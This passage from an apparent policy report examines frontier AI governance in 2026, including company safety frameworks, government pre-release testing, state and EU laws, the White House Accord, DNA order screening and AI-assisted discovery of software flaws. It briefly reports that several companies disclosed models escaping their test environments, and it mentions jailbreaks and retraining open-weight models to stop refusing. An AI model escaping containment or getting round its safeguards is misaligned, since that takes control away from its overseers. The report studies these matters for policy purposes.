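The company has still held models back. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November it postponed a public release and limited employees' use of the model. Amodei said that the classifiers against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This suggests that a short delay need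 not frighten investors, but a six-week delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety required a year.

### When a rival releases first

All three companies take account of what their rivals do. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

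Google has no separate clause about rivals, but it considers them when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a similar one with few safeguards is already public. Google therefore uses a moving baseline when it decides on release, though not when it sets its thresholds.

For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In cases the promises do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

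A serious argument supports these clauses. If attackers can already use one company's unprotected model, another company that holds back a similar one gives up revenue and protects hardly anyone. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

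But the clauses also make each company's promise depend on everyone else's. Suppose six companies each promise to keep strict safeguards unless another releases a comparable model without them. If each has a 10% chance of breaking its promise in a given year for reasons of its own, any one company faces a 41% chance that at least one of its five rivals will do so, which would free it from its promise. If it then relaxes its safeguards, its model gives the remaining companies a reason to do the same. Nobody can tell from a company's framework alone how strict the company will be, because that depends on its least careful competitor.

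Open-weight models make the problem worse. If the best of them stay only about five months behind closed models in cyber ability, the clauses would apply routinely, though they were meant for exceptional cases.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also raise standards. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

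### What rivals tell one another

A company can apply a clause about rivals only if it knows how well their safeguards work. Companies share such information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous abilities that a member finds in its own models. The Forum also publishes technical reports on testing and safeguards, which Google lists among the sources for its framework.

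The agreement is most useful against threats that its members share. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, so a company that passes on a warning helps its rivals without revealing how it trains its models. Companies have much less reason to exchange their training methods, full test results or release plans, which have commercial value. Anthropic may remove trade secrets from the public versions of its Risk Reports, and it forbids outside reviewers from revealing a model's design, cost or size. Anthropic also admits that "in many cases" it will not know enough about its competitors to tell whether its promises concerning them apply. No Chinese developer belonged to the Forum when its members signed the agreement, so the agreement did not cover the makers of the leading Chinese open-weight models.

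### Access for vetted users

A company that is not ready to release a model to the public can still give it to people who would use it for defence. On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users came through the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners.

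These defenders received the model without its cyber safeguards, which would have hindered their work because finding flaws is a dual-use skill. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later. It had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026).

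OpenAI gives more people access and withholds less. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme it introduced in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. Other customers can still use the models for ordinary programming, but OpenAI's safeguards may block their riskier security requests. Identity checks are quick and can cover thousands of people, though they are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend.

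Companies use similar exemptions for biologists, whose legitimate questions about viruses and toxins can trigger the classifiers. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to relax its safeguards only for applicants who passed a review of their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their proposed use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the model's safety document, describes a programme for life scientists in which the company reviews an institution's biosafety and security and the purpose of the work. Approved researchers get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the model should still refuse to help make a weapon. Other users keep the standard filters, which will sometimes block harmless research.

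Vetting works best for large, well-known institutions. A government agency or a bank can easily show that it has systems to defend, while an unpaid volunteer who maintains an important piece of software may have little paperwork. Vetting an institution also does not guarantee that every employee is honest or prevent account theft, so the company still has to monitor what approved users do.

Any advantage for defenders also lasts only until the company releases the model more widely or someone else publishes a comparable one, and it helps only if defenders use that time to repair the flaws they find.

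### Removing dangerous material from an open-weight model

None of these access controls work once a developer has published a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the danger earlier, by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing some of the model's hacking skills lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Moonshot therefore released a model that was somewhat less dangerous than it might have been, but still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

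The effect was probably small because hacking relies on general computer skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find errors and test its own solutions already has much of what an attacker needs, and a developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the model as a programming assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost little of its general usefulness. On 3 December it ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

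Leaving material out of a model's training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the underlying ability, and users can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. If the model never learned the material, they have to teach it, which takes suitable data, computing power and skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained without certain biological material resisted extensive attempts to restore the knowledge, although they could still use such information when someone included it in the prompt.

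The method may therefore work better for biology, where some of the danger comes from specialised knowledge, than for hacking. Anyone who retrained Kimi K3.1 Pro would have only 9.5 points to recover. Removing the material appears to take few resources and to be worth doing, but it does not make a powerful open-weight model safe to publish. Releasing an unprotected model that scores 81% could also lead Google or OpenAI to reconsider its own safeguards.

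### Companies that grade themselves

The companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their models have passed. They can also change the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google has issued four versions of its own policy since May 2024, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the latest was the only one without a press release. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it also lets a company loosen a rule just before the rule would constrain it.

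GovAI objects that Anthropic's Risk Reports still consist largely of the company's own account of itself. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent. GovAI also fears that rivals will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken theirs.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The comparison with outsiders makes this more convincing than a purely internal target, but Anthropic itself built the new testing system, ran the comparison and judged the result.

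Whether Anthropic has met one of its thresholds can depend on interpretation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's overall progress and the second about a single model. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold.

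The companies have answers to these criticisms. Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and pays for an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, though not on whether its decisions were good. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also brought in embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. In 2024 the company disclosed several lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. They included a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

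Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Its report on Argon includes the results of independent testing, and OpenAI says that it consults outside experts. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether that case is good enough.

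## Government testing and the power to hold back a release

Several governments test frontier models before the public can use them. In the United States and Britain, they test by agreement with the developer. If the testers find something alarming, they can warn the company, but the agreements don't let them forbid the release. In 2026, American officials briefly cut off access to two models using a law written for another purpose. Companies, campaigners and legislators have since argued about how a proper power to stop a release should work.

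### A model's route through American testing

An American developer usually deals first with CAISI, the testing centre that published reports on Chinese models in the summer. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

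Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with reduced or no safeguards. The tests focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix a weakness before release. The public learns only what CAISI or the company chooses to publish.

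Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a second route. It put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials can choose together. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that agencies and partners share the same 30 days of access before publication, but the law firms' summaries say the government gets access first and the partners get it afterward.

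Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see how its own model scored. Breaking Defense points out that companies also cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, although the rest of the scheme is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

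The order suits cyber risk better than biological risk. Thirty days is enough time to test a model on a cyber range, where the strongest models finish in hours, but the Active Site laboratory trial took eight weeks. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but not at hacking might never qualify as covered. The government would then have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to examine it.

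Only a small group can check how the scheme works. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had reviewed a draft of the framework with several large companies that day and had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) added that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, about a month after officials had finished it.

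A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies could prepare for rules that their smaller competitors had not read. But open-source models came up in the meetings, which Nvidia staff attended (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

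The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what officials worry about. Neither concern applies to the timetable, the confidentiality terms or the process for contesting a decision. The framework was still secret by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Events in June had already given companies reason to doubt that cooperation was entirely optional.

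### How export law stopped two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time.

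The department first let Anthropic partially redeploy Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted all restrictions, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

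American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. The law let officials act quickly, without a published test result or a court hearing, but it is a poor tool for managing dangerous models. The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A company that checked passports could have kept serving its American customers, including any who meant harm. Export rules also generally exempt published information, so they do little to control an open-weight model that is already online.

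Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to hold back a release. It asked for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Britain and the joint exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute also receives models before release under voluntary agreements. It tests them for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, for weaknesses in their safeguards and for signs that people could lose control of them. The institute is not a regulator, and no British law requires developers to hand over a model or wait for the results. Its influence comes from its expertise and from publishing its findings, since a company that released a model soon after a bad public report would have to justify the release to customers and ministers.

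The British and American institutes have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. That cooperation depends on American companies being free to send unreleased models abroad. Conner asks whether the White House framework rules out sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose early access to most of the world's strongest models, and no British law would secure that access instead.

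Both institutes belong to an international network that began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In joint exercises, members check whether testers in different countries get the same result from the same test. The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1, and small differences in how each team set up the test changed the scores. In a later round, testers compared two models across ten languages. In July 2025 the network moved on to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and tested them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

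The exercises have no direct effect on releases, and the first two rounds used models that anyone could already download. They matter because a government will hesitate to rely on a foreign test result, or to block a model because of it, if its own testers might have scored the model differently.

### Where the law can stop a release

The European Commission has the broadest written power. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, because the Act presumes that such models pose a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. It can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can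 fine a developer that refuses.

However, the developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch. Officials would normally act after a model was on the market, which is too late for an open-weight model. A voluntary code of practice partly addresses this problem, because its signatories agree to give the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time it launches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

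| Law | Who or what it covers | Duties, deadlines and penalties | Dates | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify within two weeks; test, reduce risks, report serious incidents. Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
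| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours. Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from 1 January 2027 | None |
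| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to the other two states', plus a yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; in force from the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | None |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion. Officials can order changes or suspend a service | In force since 15 August 2023 | Officials can prevent or suspend a public service |

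The three American states chose to require disclosure. California's law covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, help with a biological weapon. But a company that publishes an honest account of such a risk can still release the model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

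New York has begun registering developers, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went furthest, and its yearly audits are the first that any state has required of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic supported all three laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that transparency was the right approach while nobody knew what form the risks would take, because rules written too early could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now considers transparency insufficient.

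Penalties also differ widely. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what the same company takes in every ten minutes. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though the bad publicity might.

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The assessments focus mainly on what the service tells users, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules do not cover research or internal use that isn't offered to the Chinese public, and they were not written to stop a company from publishing weights for use abroad. The second version of the AI Safety Governance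 Framework, official guidance from 2025, discusses biological weapons and loss of control but is not binding. China can therefore keep a chatbot off its own market more easily than any Western government can, but its assessments do not necessarily examine the abilities that worry its neighbours.

### The White House Accord

In the autumn of 2026, the US government responded to the dangers of frontier models mainly with a set of promises. On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company representatives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. By the time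 of the signing, Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that models had escaped their test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases.

The accord has four layers. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as unintended access to other people's systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved.

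The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committees is less firm, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by that day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

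Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president defended the same approach that day, preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

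The accord improves on company frameworks by calling for an outside check of all six signatories, at least a year before Illinois will. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to hold back a model that does badly. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Unless that happens, a company that missed a deadline would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

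### Rival plans for a federal power

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified them. It proposes mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold, covering four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private evaluators. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

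*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

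A court hearing would obviously appeal to a company whose models officials had switched off in June without one. A judge could demand evidence, making it harder for a government to punish a critic under the pretext of safety. But it could be hard to prove that a biological threat is "imminent". Officials could show a judge a model breaking into a hardened network, but their evidence on biology would be less direct. It might show that a model would help a capable attacker, but not that an attack was close. If the court insisted on imminence, the government might be able to prove its case only when it was too late to prevent an attack.

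By November, Amodei was proposing a broader law. Its five principles include risk assessments, testing, a controlled pace of development, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, published its own plan on 8 December. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, argued that the AI sector would not save itself. That is close to the opposite of the accord's premise. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before release for models at the "true frontier". It would also give officials graduated powers in advance, from demanding more information or stronger safeguards to cutting off access to computing power or placing a technology under stronger public control.

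Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt a release it considered too dangerous. Smith would also bar private companies from building AI designed to break encryption, and from letting AI improve itself with unlimited compute and no meaningful human oversight. The paper more cautiously calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits. In a television interview, Smith went further than both proposals, suggesting that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company such as Microsoft.

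Microsoft's plan would bar a frontier developer from releasing a model until the government had tested it. Anthropic's leaked bill would let the developer go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge to intervene. An understaffed testing office could therefore hold up harmless models for months under Microsoft's plan, while a slow court could leave a dangerous model in use under the bill.

Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, to spare small developers rules they could not meet. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can recall these models once they are released, and some of their developers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, are not small. And since only the "true frontier" would face mandatory tests, a model that caught up with last year's most dangerous system would not have to be tested, even if that system had needed strict safeguards. Microsoft partly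 addresses this by proposing to use the months between a breakthrough and its spread to strengthen whatever attackers might target, through faster software repairs and better screening of customers who order DNA. Cloud companies would also have to identify the customers renting the most computing power. This could catch some misuse of open-weight models, but not by people with enough hardware of their own.

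### Asking a court to halt development

Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A win would amount to a scaling pause, since it would apply to training as well as release.

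The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses the companies' own statements against them, including their leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The plaintiffs can ask why a company should be free to sell a product it describes in those terms.

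California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges order a business to stop an unfair practice. But private plaintiffs must normally show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. The governor also vetoed a ban, and a year later the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose to require disclosure in SB 53. The companies can cite this history, and a judge may be reluctant to impose a ban by injunction when the state declined to enact one.

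Amodei's wider objection is that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. An order from a San Francisco court would bind the five defendants but leave Chinese developers free to continue. The plaintiffs could still have some effect without winning outright. If the case survives the first motions to dismiss, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risks they have so far described only in their own reports.

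## Screening DNA orders and repairing software

Some defenses work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can turn away a dangerous customer whether that person got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Once a hospital repairs a flaw in its software, no intruder can exploit that flaw. These defenses matter more as open-weight models improve.

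### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists often order DNA from a company, which makes it from a sequence they send and ships it to them. They can also make it in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes these suppliers and machines as the place where a digital capability becomes a physical one. Someone with a research protocol written by an AI model still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to carry it out.

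Recent national and industry rules share a tiered approach to checking customers who order DNA, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. The supplier confirms every customer's identity, but asks about legitimacy and purpose only when software finds that the order includes a "sequence of concern", which is DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

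Trained staff review any order the software flags. They may ask what the customer plans to do and whether the customer's institution has approved it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that, under the British guidance, they may also need proof that the customer is legally authorised to have the sequence. Staff review is necessary because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous organisms. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier refuses the order and can alert the authorities.

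### How much of the market takes part

Screening began as a voluntary industry practice. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and it now has 36 members with about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures can be true because a few large companies sell most of the DNA, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

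The difference between counting suppliers and counting sales matters when governments or funders set targets. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The consortium has already reached a similar figure, but as a share of sales, so hundreds of small suppliers would have to start screening to meet this target.

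Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff and may lose customers who want faster delivery, while nobody can verify a competitor's claim to screen, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out. This helps explain why large American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market. Scientists and AI developers called for such a law in June 2026 in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

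### Who has to screen

No government in the table below yet has a national law in force that requires every supplier to screen orders. Most of the information comes from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), which appeared a month before the new American policy.

| Place | Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from approved suppliers | Issued 5 November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
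| European Union | Proposed duty on all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA, with penalties of up to 5% of global annual revenue | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary since October 2024; ministers are considering a law |
| New Zealand | Proposed duty within a wider bill on gene technology | Stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
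| China and India | No national policy | Some large Chinese suppliers screen through the industry consortium |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers certified their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards and test the screening services, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Approved suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under new rules, benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

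The penalties fall on the buyer. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a violation can cost a researcher federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their laboratories' purchases. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could revise it. The institute's duties also depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the change real progress but doubted that the money would arrive.

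Congress could cover everyone else through legislation. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. Panjabi notes that the Senate bill had not advanced between January and October.

American rules can also influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30–40% of worldwide purchases. They argue that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. The November policy will cover fewer orders because it applies only to buyers with federal funding.

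The European proposal is broader but further from taking effect. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that in June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive but held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) says that one option for Britain is to amend existing laws to require screening, but that a British rule would achieve little without similar rules in the other main centres of DNA synthesis. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) finds screening consistent with the convention, so a common standard would fit existing international law. Political mistrust is a greater obstacle. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rivalry between the United States and China discourages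 suppliers from sharing information about suspicious customers, even though large companies in both countries follow the same industry protocol.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed repair

Defenders against cyberattack must find and repair weaknesses in programs that people already use. When someone finds a possible flaw, a specialist first checks whether it is real and how serious it is, which is called triage. The finder then reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteer responsible for the program. The maintainer writes, tests and publishes a repair, called a patch. Finders normally withhold the details until the patch is published or an agreed period ends. Each computer stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch, which can take a long time in a hospital or factory that cannot easily switch off its machines.

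AI has accelerated the first step far more than the others. The best public record of what happened next comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

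Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and one in the video software FFmpeg had gone undetected through more than five million automated tests, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic feared that the model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year, Nolan reported, and it expected others to develop similar abilities before long. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. The software developer Simon Willison could not use the model either, but he judged that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

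Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join. Anthropic had said in an earlier update that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

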